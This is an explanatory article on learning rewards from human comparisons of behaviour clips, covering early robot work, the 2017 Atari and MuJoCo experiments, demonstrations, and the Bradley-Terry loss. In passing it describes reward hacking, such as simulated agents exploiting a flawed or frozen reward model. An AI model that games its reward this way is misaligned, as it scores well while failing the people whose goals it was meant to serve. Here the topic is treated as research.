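# Learning Rewards from Human Comparisons in Agents That Do Not Use Language

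## Rewards, comparisons and the work that came before chatbots

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, given according to rules that a designer has set. Preference-based reinforcement learning instead derives the reward from human judgements. A person watches pairs of short clips of the program's behaviour and says which of the two is better. From these choices, a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict how much people would value a stretch of behaviour, and the program trains on those predictions. Researchers first developed the method for robots and control problems, about a decade before chatbots made it famous under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

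### A robot that should do a backflip

Take a simulated robot, a torso on a single jointed leg, that should learn to do a backflip. At each time step $t$ the robot's control program, the *agent*, receives an observation $o_t$ (joint angles, speeds, the height of the torso) and sends back an action $a_t$ (how hard to turn each joint). The *policy* is the function, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning the environment also returns a reward $r_t$, and training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to make the expected sum of rewards as large as possible:

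$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A *trajectory* is a sequence of observations and actions. A *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory, $\sigma = ((o_0,a_0),\dots,(o_{k-1},a_{k-1}))$, which a person sees as a clip.

Someone has to write the formula for $r_t$. This is fairly easy for running forwards, since forward speed is close to what we want, but harder for a backflip. If the formula rewards backward rotation, a robot can score well by toppling over and rolling along the floor. If it rewards height, the robot can hop, and if it rewards being upright, the robot can stand still. If the three terms are added together, someone has to choose the weights, and training will settle on whichever mixture is easiest to collect. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for behaviour that scores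 highly on the reward but fails to do what people wanted. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that breaking the task into rewarded steps often makes the problem worse, because the steps usually accompany success but have no value without it.

Recognising a backflip is much easier than writing a reward for one. Anyone who has seen a backflip can also say which of two failed attempts came closer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues built their method for tasks like this, where people can recognise the right behaviour but may be unable to produce it. They trained a simulated robot to do backflips with about an hour of human feedback, although they saw no clear way to write a reward for the task.

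They also defined exactly how comparisons relate to rewards. The notation $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$ means that the person prefers the first segment. A reward function $r$ *generates* the person's preferences if $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$ whenever $r$ gives $\sigma^1$ a larger total reward than $\sigma^2$. On a benchmark task where researchers already have such an $r$, they can hide it from the agent during training and use it afterwards to grade the result. They can also have a program, called a *synthetic oracle*, use $r$ to answer the comparison queries in place of a person. The backflip has no such $r$, so the only test is to have people watch the videos.

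### What each kind of feedback asks of a person

A person could instead demonstrate the task. Imitation learning copies the demonstrated actions, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. Both need a good demonstration, which can be hard to provide. A gymnast could not demonstrate a flip for a simulated torso on one leg, because the two bodies move too differently, so somebody would have to steer the simulated joints through the flip by hand. Kaufmann and colleagues list three further difficulties. Demonstrations do not determine a unique reward (a reward that is the same everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the demonstrated one). The agent struggles to do better than its teacher. People also often demonstrate something different from what they would want a machine to do.

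Numerical ratings don't require that skill, but raters have to use the scale consistently. A six out of ten given on Monday, when every attempt is bad, has to mean the same as a six given on Friday, when most attempts are decent. Comparisons avoid this problem because the rater sees both clips. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give than ratings in some domains, and just as useful for learning people's preferences.

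In TAMER, a system that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, a trainer watches the agent act and signals approval or disapproval as it goes along. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, TAMER treats this signal as a measure of how good the action is, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards, whereas a later system, COACH, treats it as a measure of how much better the action is than what the current policy would usually do. COACH's interpretation allows for a trainer who stops approving of an action once the agent does it routinely. Live feedback can also take a lot of the trainer's time. Christiano and colleagues note that in COACH the agent learns only during episodes in which the trainer gives feedback, and a good policy for an Atari game can take thousands of hours of play. TAMER does learn a model of the reward, but it was tested in much simpler settings, where the agent could learn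 the desired policy quickly.

Comparisons require the least from the person, who watches two clips and picks one, and need not be present while the agent practises. But each answer carries only about one bit of information. It does not show how much better the preferred clip was, or which moment in it led to the choice. The method is therefore practical only if it needs few answers, and the early work was largely an attempt to find out how few would be enough.

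### Early experiments, 2011 to 2016

Two groups independently arrived at preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. In France, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) wrote *Preference-Based Policy Learning* with swarms of small robots in mind. The desired behaviour is that of the whole swarm, so it is hard to say what reward a single robot should get. An expert can hardly take a robot's place to show it what to do, but she can watch and judge. In their procedure, the robot runs a candidate policy, the expert ranks the run against earlier ones, the program updates its estimate of what she values, and a search uses that estimate to find the next candidate.

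The estimate needed something to work on. The weights of the robot's neural network would not do, because a tiny change in them can send a robot left at an obstacle where it used to go right. Akrour and colleagues instead recorded the sensor and motor readings at every step, grouped similar readings into clusters, and described each run by a vector $\mu$ giving the fraction of time spent in each cluster. A run's score was then a weighted sum, $J(\mu) = \langle w, \mu\rangle$, and the weights came from solving

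$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_{i,j}\xi_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w,\mu_i\rangle - \langle w,\mu_j\rangle \ge 1-\xi_{ij},\ \ \xi_{ij}\ge 0$$

for every pair in which the expert ranked run $i$ above run $j$. Each preferred run should outscore the other by a margin of one, and $\xi_{ij}$ measures how far a pair falls short. This is already a small reward model, since $w$ puts a value on each kind of situation the robot meets. It puts a value of zero on situations the robot has never met, which gives no reason to look for them, so the search also paid a bonus for runs unlike the earlier ones.

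In a maze, a robot with infrared sensors that reached only six centimetres got to the goal after 39 demonstrations on average. A search that used the expert's preferences directly, without a learned estimate to filter out poor candidates, needed 140. However, a rule replaced the human expert in these trials, selecting whichever run came closer to the goal or reached it sooner. The trials also took place in a simulator, although the method was meant for robots without one.

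The next step was to choose more carefully what to show. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, reduced the question to a single bit: is this run better than the best one so far? To pick the run, the algorithm considers all the weight vectors $w$ that agree with the answers already given. If $u$ is a possible new run and $u^*$ the current best, its value as a query is

$$\mathrm{EUS}(u) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[\max\left(\langle w,u\rangle,\ \langle w,u^*\rangle\right)\right]$$

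or how good the winner of the comparison should turn out to be. The exact average is too expensive to compute, so APRIL uses one representative $w$ for the case where the new run wins and another for the case where it loses. One test was the mountain car, an underpowered car that has to rock its way out of a valley. The other was a simulated cancer treatment, in which the policy sets a drug dose each month and trades tumour size against toxicity. On both, APRIL caught up after 15 iterations with inverse reinforcement learning, which had started from an expert's trajectory and had found the best policy in about 7 and 2 iterations. One good demonstration, where one exists, is evidently worth a fair number of comparisons. Here too a rule gave the answers.

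*Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng et al., 2011), the other starting point, compares actions rather than whole runs. From a given state, the program tries each action, follows its current policy from there, and compares the results. A learning algorithm called a label ranker then learns to rank the available actions in any state. The cancer simulation shows why comparisons are useful. The researchers who first built it used ordinary reinforcement learning, so they had to assign a numerical reward to a patient's death. They chose −60, but it is hard to say why that would be more correct than −40 or −200.

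By 2012 the same group had a formal framework that used no such number. A numerical reward puts all trajectories in a single order, but comparisons need not. A treatment that the patient survives is better than one that kills her. If she would survive either of two treatments, one may leave a smaller tumour and the other cause less toxicity, and the framework can treat such a pair as incomparable. One policy is then at least as good as another if, for every trajectory, it is at least as likely to produce that trajectory or a better one. There may be several best policies with no way to rank them. Methods that fit a reward model cannot represent incomparable pairs, because a reward model puts every clip on one scale. When a rater declares two clips incomparable, Christiano and colleagues leave the pair out of the data. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014) kept closer to the framework,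 with an evolutionary search that selects among policies using only pairwise comparisons of sample runs.

The move from whole runs to clips came from Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. Judging a complete run, they argued, requires the expert to know how well a policy ought to perform, whereas two short snippets are easy to take in. They also observed that with trajectories "the expert need not share a language with the agent". Both snippets start from the same state, and the model supposes that the expert has a target policy $\theta^*$ in mind and favours the snippet closer to what that policy would have done:

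$$P(\xi_i \succ \xi_j) = \Phi\left(\frac{d(\xi_j,\theta^*) - d(\xi_i,\theta^*)}{\sigma_r}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the expected distance between a snippet and the target policy's behaviour, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\sigma_r$ sets how often the expert errs when the two distances are close. Bayesian inference turns the answers into a probability distribution over target policies, and the method picks the next query where that distribution is most uncertain. On the mountain car problem, 50 queries chosen this way did as well as more than 500 random ones. Choosing queries helped much less on two of the four test problems. For a simulated acrobat, random queries found the target after 25 answers, which left little room for improvement.

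All these query counts probably underestimate how many questions a person would have to answer, because the expert in the main experiments was a program with a fixed criterion. Wilson and colleagues added random errors to the program's answers, but a person can also get bored or change their mind about what they like. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag later tried their approach on a physical robot, the small e-puck, in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*.

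The tasks were small too. Christiano and colleagues describe the later Akrour papers as dealing with small discrete problems and continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, and as assuming a reward linear in hand-coded features. That description of the reward fits Wilson and colleagues reasonably well, since their policies used features such as powers of the car's position and speed. It only partly fits *APRIL*, whose features came from clustering and, according to Akrour and colleagues, require no domain knowledge. But *APRIL* still scored each run with a weighted sum over a summary of it, and nobody had shown that this would work for a robot with dozens of joints or for the raw screen of a video game.

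### From 2017 to language models

The 2017 work replaced the weighted sum with deep neural networks, used answers from people as well as a synthetic oracle, and moved to Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. It still asked for comparisons between clips. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as the Akrour papers, using less than ten times as much human time.

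In 2019 researchers at OpenAI applied the method to a language model, GPT-2, asking people to compare passages of text instead of clips. In 2020 they used it to train a model to summarise online posts. Early in 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a model trained in this way to follow instructions, and ChatGPT followed in November.

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the term "RLHF" to papers from 2021 and 2022, where it initially meant the same thing as preference-based reinforcement learning. The 2017 paper, now a standard citation for RLHF, uses the older term for its own work. Some authors reserve the older term for methods that learn a policy directly from preferences, without a reward model, though Wirth and colleagues did not do so in the main earlier survey, from 2017. Kaufmann and colleagues treat RLHF as the wider category. They limit preference-based reinforcement learning to relative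 judgements, meaning comparisons and rankings of trajectories, states or actions, while RLHF also includes numerical scores, corrections, advice about actions and comments in ordinary language. In everyday use, RLHF now mostly refers to training language models, so the older name is clearer for a robot that learns from pairs of clips.

The backflipping robot trains in a simulator that engineers wrote. A *world model* is a learned model that predicts what will happen after an action. An agent can plan by trying out actions in the world model before taking one, or it can train on trajectories that the model generates.

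An *experience-driven agent* learns mainly from its own interaction with an environment rather than from human-written data. David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in 2025 that AI should move towards such agents. The backflipping robot is a small example, since it learns only from its own attempts and the human comparisons.

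## The training loop in MuJoCo and Atari

To test whether comparisons could train deep neural networks, Christiano and colleagues chose tasks that ordinary reinforcement learning could mostly handle in 2017. Some were in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed robots hop, run and swim, and the others were Atari 2600 games, which the agent plays from the screen image. Each task has a built-in reward, which the team hid from the agent and used to grade its performance.

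### Three processes side by side

The method keeps two neural networks, the policy $\pi$ and a reward model $\hat r$, which takes an observation and an action and returns a number. Three processes work on them:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the sum of the predicted rewards $\hat r(o_t,a_t)$.
2. A program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, out of the resulting trajectories and sends them to a person to compare.
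3. Supervised learning refits $\hat r$ to the comparisons collected so far.

The processes run asynchronously, so the robot keeps practising on the current reward model while the person is still looking at clips of earlier attempts. New answers change the predicted rewards, which changes the robot's behaviour and the clips that the person sees next. In Matthew Rahtz's *learning from human preferences*, an independent reimplementation, the process that runs the policy offers new clips only when the queue is empty and throws the rest away, because clips are easy to produce. The program never drops an answer, because each one takes a person's time.

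At the start the policy's weights are random and the robot only flails. In the robot experiments a quarter of all comparisons came from this untrained policy. In Atari the first 500 did, and the reward model trained on them before the policy began to learn, since a policy that follows an untrained reward model may pick up habits it never loses. Questions then became rarer. After $T$ frames of robot training the rate was proportional to

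$$\frac{2\times10^6}{T+2\times10^6}$$

which means that it had halved after two million frames. The team wanted a decent reward model early on, but also needed answers about situations that the agent would reach only later.

Each clip began in whatever state the agent happened to be in, whereas Wilson and colleagues started both clips of a query from the same state. A person might therefore have to compare a robot lying on its back with one in mid-stride. The team told the hired contractors to ignore how the agent had got into its starting state and pick the clip "in which better things happen". They could choose the left clip, choose the right one, call a tie, or say they couldn't tell. The program stored a choice as $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ and a tie as $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and discarded the pair if the person couldn't tell.

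### Keeping the task out of the environment

Standard benchmarks reveal a good deal about the task even when the reward is hidden. In the usual version of the hopping robot, the episode ends when the robot falls over. An agent that receives the same positive reward at every step will learn to stay upright, because it collects more reward the longer the episode lasts. According to the documentation for imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning and imitation algorithms, a reward learner can solve two common benchmarks of this kind by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative.

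Christiano and colleagues therefore removed these endings. In the robot tasks, they replaced them with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they hid the loss of a life and the end of the game, so that play looked like one continuous episode. They also covered the score, the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in the racing game Enduro, because a network could have read the reward off the screen.

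For the robots, the team also removed the penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints, from the standard reward formulas. People watching a clip can't see torques, so the penalty could not have influenced their choices.

The contractors, by contrast, knew a lot about the task. For the hopper, their instructions put movement to the right first and used the height of the robot's centre as a tie-breaker. For Atari, they had to play the game for five minutes before judging. These benchmark experiments therefore tested whether people could pass on a goal they had been told about, not whether they would agree on what good behaviour looks like without instructions.

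### Results on the robots and the games

The eight robot tasks ranged from balancing a pendulum, which is about as hard as the problems in earlier work, to making a four-legged "ant" walk. With 700 human answers per task, the agents did nearly as well on all eight as agents trained on the true reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. The team also trained agents with 350, 700 and 1,400 answers from a synthetic oracle. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient on every task except the ant. There they did better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer an upright robot. With 1,400 synthetic answers, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The learned reward may have been easier to learn from, but in the published version Christiano and colleagues add that the scale of the rewards or the way the team encouraged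 random actions could also explain the result.

The human results rest on less evidence than the synthetic ones, since each human curve shows a single run while the others average five. Because time was short, one of the researchers answered the comparisons for two of the eight robots. Training on a learned reward was less stable than training on the true one, even where the average result was the same.

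The seven Atari games were harder, and the team collected 5,500 human answers per game. For synthetic answers, the paper's text repeats the query counts from the robot experiments, but its results are for 3,300 and 5,500. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic answers were enough to match ordinary reinforcement learning or come close. In Seaquest and Qbert, the agent got near that level but took longer. In Space Invaders and Breakout, it never matched ordinary reinforcement learning, though it often passed the first level of Space Invaders and scored 20 in Breakout, or 50 with enough answers. Training on human answers usually worked about as well as training on the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as training on 40% fewer synthetic ones.

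When trained on human answers, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of this game are confusing. That seems plausible, because the oracle judged clips of the same length and the agent eventually learned from its answers. In the blog post *Learning through human feedback*, three of the same researchers, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), wrote more bluntly that the system "failed to work at all" in games like Qbert and Breakout. The paper's scores for Breakout are better than this description suggests.

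In Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained on the contractors' answers beat the one trained on the true score. A car that steers at random hardly ever overtakes another, so the agent with the true score had little to learn from, and synthetic answers did not help. The contractors, however, preferred clips in which the car made any progress towards overtaking.

### Behaviours that had no score

The same settings also produced behaviours that had no benchmark reward. After 900 answers, the hopper could do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. After 800 answers, a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah ran forwards on one leg. In Enduro, about 1,300 answers taught the agent to keep its car level with the others instead of passing them, though changes in the background disrupted this. The researchers gave all these answers themselves, so the evidence that untrained people can use the method comes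 from the benchmark tasks.

It turns out that someone could write a reward for the backflip after all. It appears in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the company's announcement of the work:

$$r = \text{backroll}\times\left(1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{vel\_act} + 0.05\,\text{backslide}\right)$$

Backroll is backward rotation, backslide is backward movement, and vel_act multiplies the force at each joint by the joint's speed. Writing this reward by hand took two hours. Answering the comparisons took people less than one hour, during which the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. The hand-written reward did produce a backflip, but OpenAI called it "a lot less elegant". This was one test on one task, and the people judging elegance had developed the method, but it gives an idea of how much human time comparisons can save.

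Rahtz reproduced the Enduro behaviour using human answers, in a version of the game with a time limit so that the weather didn't change. He spent about an hour comparing 500 pairs of clips of random driving, half an hour training the reward model and another hour training the policy while he kept answering. He used a single reward model, randomly chosen clips and a constant rate of questions, so this task evidently didn't need some of the original method's refinements. He also noticed that his answers covered nearly every position a car can have on the track, so it is unclear whether the reward model learned a general idea of driving level with other cars or largely memorised the examples.

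### Clips against frames, comparisons against scores

Christiano and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time to see which parts mattered. On the robots, they replaced the clips with single time steps, which changed performance a great deal. Matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons. In general, longer clips were more useful per clip for training the reward model, but less useful per frame.

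The best clip length therefore depends on how long raters take to answer. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was happening, and cutting clips to less than one or two seconds hardly made them faster. With longer clips, answer time grew roughly linearly with clip length. The team chose about the shortest length in this linear range, 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 for Atari. Raters often found longer Atari clips easier to compare, because a single frame gives little context.

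They also replaced the comparisons with scores. For each clip the oracle reported the exact total reward, and the reward model learned to predict it. On the robots this worked much worse than comparisons, even though a number contains more information than a choice between two clips. This was probably because the rewards vary so widely in size that they are hard to predict. In the Atari games, where the team had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better. Human scores would presumably have done even worse than the oracle's exact ones, since people are less consistent when they score clips than when they compare them.

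On some tasks, choosing clips at random for people to compare worked better than choosing clips on which several reward models disagreed. Collecting all the comparisons at the start worked badly, because the agent later found ways to exploit a reward model that was no longer being trained.

### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, set out to fix two weaknesses of the method. An agent that explores at random, guided only by preferences, may visit few kinds of situation, so its clips resemble each other and the person has little to say about them. Comparisons are also slow, at a few hundred bits per hour. Their remedy was to let an expert play first:

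1. A professional game tester plays between three and nine episodes of each game.
2. The policy learns to imitate them. It estimates the value of every possible action, and training pushes the value of the tester's action above the others by a fixed margin.
3. The policy plays, and an annotator compares 500 pairs of clips. In some runs the program adds 1,000 more pairs by matching each of these clips with a random clip of the tester and marking the tester's as better.
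4. The reward model trains on these pairs, and the policy trains on the demonstrations again, now with predicted rewards.
5. For 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each, the policy plays, the annotator compares new clips, and the reward model trains on the answers.

The full schedule used 6,800 answers, and other runs used a half, a quarter or a sixth of that. Most answers came from a synthetic oracle. The team kept six of the earlier games and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which an agent has to explore a lot before it scores. The table gives average scores with the full schedule. The last column gives scores for the same kind of agent trained with demonstrations and the game's true score.

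| Game | Tester | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | not reported | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
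| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

With only about 1,000 comparisons, the combination beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Elsewhere in the paper, Ibarz and colleagues name Private Eye as the only exception, apparently because they count the runs with more comparisons. In that game, comparisons badly hurt performance unless the program also added the automatic pairs, as it did for the scores in the table.

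"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" reports superhuman play in Pong and Enduro, but "superhuman" here means better than the human tester, who usually lost at Pong and whose driving in Enduro the paper describes as relatively poor. The demonstrations lowered the agent's performance in Enduro because it was partly imitating someone who played worse than it did. By the same standard, Breakout might also count as superhuman, since the agent averaged 85 and the tester's best score was 79.

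Demonstrations made a large difference in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert, but no significant difference in most of the other games. In Qbert, agents with demonstrations played better after about 1,100 answers than agents without them did after 6,800. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode, brought a clear improvement.

The poor scores in Seaquest come partly from hiding the end of the game. The player controls a submarine that has to surface for air. The agent never learned to surface, because the penalty for running out of air was small and staying down gave it more time to shoot.

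### What an agent never does, nobody can compare

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through underground chambers, collecting keys and jewels and avoiding traps and enemies. Reaching even the first key takes a long and precise sequence of moves. Random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018).

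The 500 pairs of clips at the start of training contain 25,000 steps, at 25 steps per clip. If the agent plays at random, the chance that any of these clips shows a reward is about 5%. All 6,800 pairs in the full schedule cover only 340,000 steps, so an agent that never got beyond random play would probably finish training without a reward appearing in any clip the oracle compared. The oracle labels two clips without a reward as a tie. A reward model that gives every situation the same value fits those ties perfectly, but the policy can't learn from it which actions are better.

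Unlike the oracle, a human annotator knows that the key matters and could prefer a clip in which the player moves towards it. Annotators rewarded this kind of progress in Enduro, where even a poor driver sometimes closes in on another car. But they can't favour a clip in which the player picks up the key if no such clip exists. Rewarding intermediate steps is also risky. In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, and the agent got stuck repeating fruitless movements, even though it had demonstrations to learn from. Training on this game was also unusually sensitive to mistakes in the answers, and people got between 5% and 10% of them wrong.

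Montezuma's Revenge is also hard for agents trained on the true score. DQN, the standard Atari algorithm at the time, scored zero after 200 million frames, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Ibarz and colleagues gave their agents the same amount of play. An agent that never reaches a reward can't learn from it, whether the reward comes from the game or from a person. This is more frustrating with comparisons, because the person knows what the agent should do but can't tell it. She can show it with a demonstration. By the end of 2018, a single demonstration was enough for reinforcement learning to make progress in the game, if each episode started from a well-chosen point in the demonstration.

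A milder form of the problem appears on tasks where rewards are easy to find. An agent that trains on the current reward model does more of what the model already scores highly. Its clips become alike, so the answers refine the model's scores for this one kind of behaviour but provide little information about alternatives. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) showed this on a simple navigation task. After four answers, the reward model scored the wrong region highest. A single agent was still stuck there after 20 answers, while a group of three agents had got out.

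One agent in the group simply maximises the learned reward $r_\phi$. Each of the others, numbered $i$, maximises

$$r_\phi(s,a)+\lambda\log q_\psi(i\mid s)$$

Here $q_\psi(i\mid s)$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that agent $i$, rather than another agent, produced the state $s$. The bonus rewards an agent for visiting states the others don't. It applies only while the agent's return under the learned reward is at least 90% of the first agent's, so that the group doesn't learn useless behaviour. The bonus resembles the one for novel runs in Akrour's 2011 work.

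Variety also makes the clips easier to tell apart. When the oracle answered at random on pairs whose returns differed by less than 10%, the group reached a return of about 750 on a walking task, compared with about 400 for a leading single-agent method. With a perfect oracle, the two performed about equally, and on the navigation task the group's advantage had disappeared by the tenth answer. Driss and colleagues used no human answers, and their locomotion and maze tasks give rewards much sooner than Montezuma's Revenge does.

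In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) study exploration theoretically. Their algorithm explores by adding randomness, and one version also collects batches of trajectory pairs and picks the most informative ones for comparison. They prove that the resulting policy approaches the best one, but the proof assumes that a reinforcement learning routine can find a good policy once it has a reward, which DQN could not do in Montezuma's Revenge.

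## How a choice between two clips becomes a reward

A comparison shows which of two clips a person liked better, but the agent needs a number at every time step. To get from one to the other, the reward model relies on an assumption about how people choose. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. First add up the predicted rewards in each clip, so that $R_1 = \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1,a_t^1)$, and likewise for $R_2$. The probability that the person picks the first clip is then

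$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of $R_1-R_2$, so only the difference matters. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to give the probability that one beats the other. The sum has no discount factor, so an event counts the same wherever in the clip it happens.

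### Fitting the reward model to the answers

Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \left[\mu \log \hat P + (1-\mu)\log(1-\hat P)\right]$$

where the sum runs over all the answers, $\hat P$ is the predicted probability for the first clip, and $\mu$ is 1 if the person picked that clip, 0 if they picked the other and $\tfrac12$ for a tie.

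Suppose the rewards in the first clip add up to 3 and those in the second to 2. The difference is 1, and the predicted probability that the person picks the first clip is 0.73. The derivative of the loss with respect to $R_1$ is $\hat P-\mu$, and training moves the score in the opposite direction:

| Answer | Loss | Push on the first clip's score | Push on the second clip's score |
|---|---|---|---|
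| First clip | 0.31 | +0.27 | −0.27 |
| Second clip | 1.31 | −0.73 | +0.73 |
| Tie | 0.81 | −0.23 | +0.23 |

An answer that agrees with the prediction moves the scores slightly further apart, and one that contradicts it moves them much more strongly in the opposite direction. Since $R_1$ is a sum, the update pushes the predicted reward at every time step in a clip equally. If a person prefers a clip in which the robot stumbles and then recovers, the update favors the stumble as much as the recovery. The model can learn that stumbling is bad only from other clips, where people reject it.

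People also sometimes press the wrong key, even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the prediction to $0.9\hat P + 0.05$, or 0.71 in the example. The correction matters more when the scores are far apart. If they differ by 10 and the person picks the lower-scoring clip, the push is almost 1 without the correction and less than 0.001 with it. A single mistaken answer then has very little effect, but so does a correct answer when the model's scores are far apart in the wrong order.

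### What the comparisons leave open

Adding the same constant $c$ to the reward at every step adds $kc$ to the total of every clip of $k$ steps. The differences between these totals stay the same, so comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine $c$. The constant can matter a great deal if an episode can end early.

One example is a cleaning robot that should return to its dock. It receives a reward of −1 for each step on bare floor and −2 for each step on carpet. The episode ends when the robot docks or after ten steps. The dock is three steps away over bare floor.

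| | Original reward | With 2 added to every step |
|---|---|---|
| Clip of two steps on bare floor | −2 | 2 |
| Clip of one step on bare floor, one on carpet | −3 | 1 |
| Probability of preferring the first clip | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Driving straight to the dock | −3 | 3 |
| Driving back and forth on bare floor for ten steps | −10 | 10 |

The two rewards fit the comparisons equally well, but the robot should dock as soon as it can under the original reward and never dock under the other.

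If all episodes have the same length, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, suspect that this partly explains why researchers so often force episodes to a fixed length, as Christiano and colleagues did. They also found that, without a fix, reward models based on sums performed extremely badly in small grid worlds where episodes could end early. One fix is to let clips continue past the end of an episode. The reward for those extra steps is zero by definition, so comparisons that include them can determine the constant.

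In the Atari and robot experiments, the researchers shifted the predicted rewards to have an average of zero. This would be risky if episodes could end early, because an agent could increase its total reward by prolonging an episode when its steps score above average, or by ending it when they score below.

Comparisons also give little information about how large a reward is. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy, so researchers can rescale them to suit the learning algorithm, but their relative sizes do matter. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a person choosing between rewards of 10 and 11 gives the same answer as one choosing between 10 and 100. The model can learn the difference only if its training clips happen to include rewards in between. Ibarz and colleagues also report that in Seaquest, the comparisons failed to convey how much larger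 the reward is for collecting all the divers and bringing them to the surface than for shooting enemies.

Knox and colleagues use a gamble to show why a reward learned from such choices can lead to the wrong policy. A safe action earns nothing, while a risky one earns either a prize or −10, with equal chances. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A person who always picks the clip with the higher reward gives the same answers in both cases. Someone who errs as the Bradley-Terry model predicts would reveal the size of the prize, but only through mistakes too rare to measure in an experiment with human raters. They would pick the safe clip over the prize about once in 8,000 times if the prize is 9, and once in 60,000 if it is 11.

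### Changes to a reward that make no difference

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general way to check. Let $f$ map a reward function to data, such as an ordering of trajectories, and let $g$ map it to the thing we want, such as an optimal policy. No amount of this data can distinguish two reward functions with $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$. The ambiguity is harmless if every such pair also has $g(R_1)=g(R_2)$.

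The standard example of a harmless change is *potential shaping*. Choose a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, for every state $s$, with zero for states that end the episode. Then replace the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Researchers have known since 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. In a task that never ends, adding a constant $c$ to every step's reward is the same as potential shaping with a potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. If the task can end, the final state must have a potential of zero, so shaping adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ on the last step. This makes up for all the later bonuses the agent gives up by finishing. A plain constant adds only $c$ on that step, so the agent has a reason not to finish, which explains the trouble with the cleaning robot.

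However, comparisons of clips can detect potential shaping. If $\gamma$ is close to 1, the terms that shaping adds over a clip sum to about the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. The clips in the Atari and robot experiments started and ended in different states, so shaping could change which clip had the higher total. Comparisons may therefore distinguish between two rewards that lead to the same behaviour, yet fail to distinguish between a reward that leads a robot to dock and one that leads it not to.

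### Do people add up rewards?

So far we have assumed that people judge a clip by the reward collected in it, its *partial return*. Knox and colleagues give a counterexample. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the other, a car that was about to crash is only scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the scrape reduces the reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

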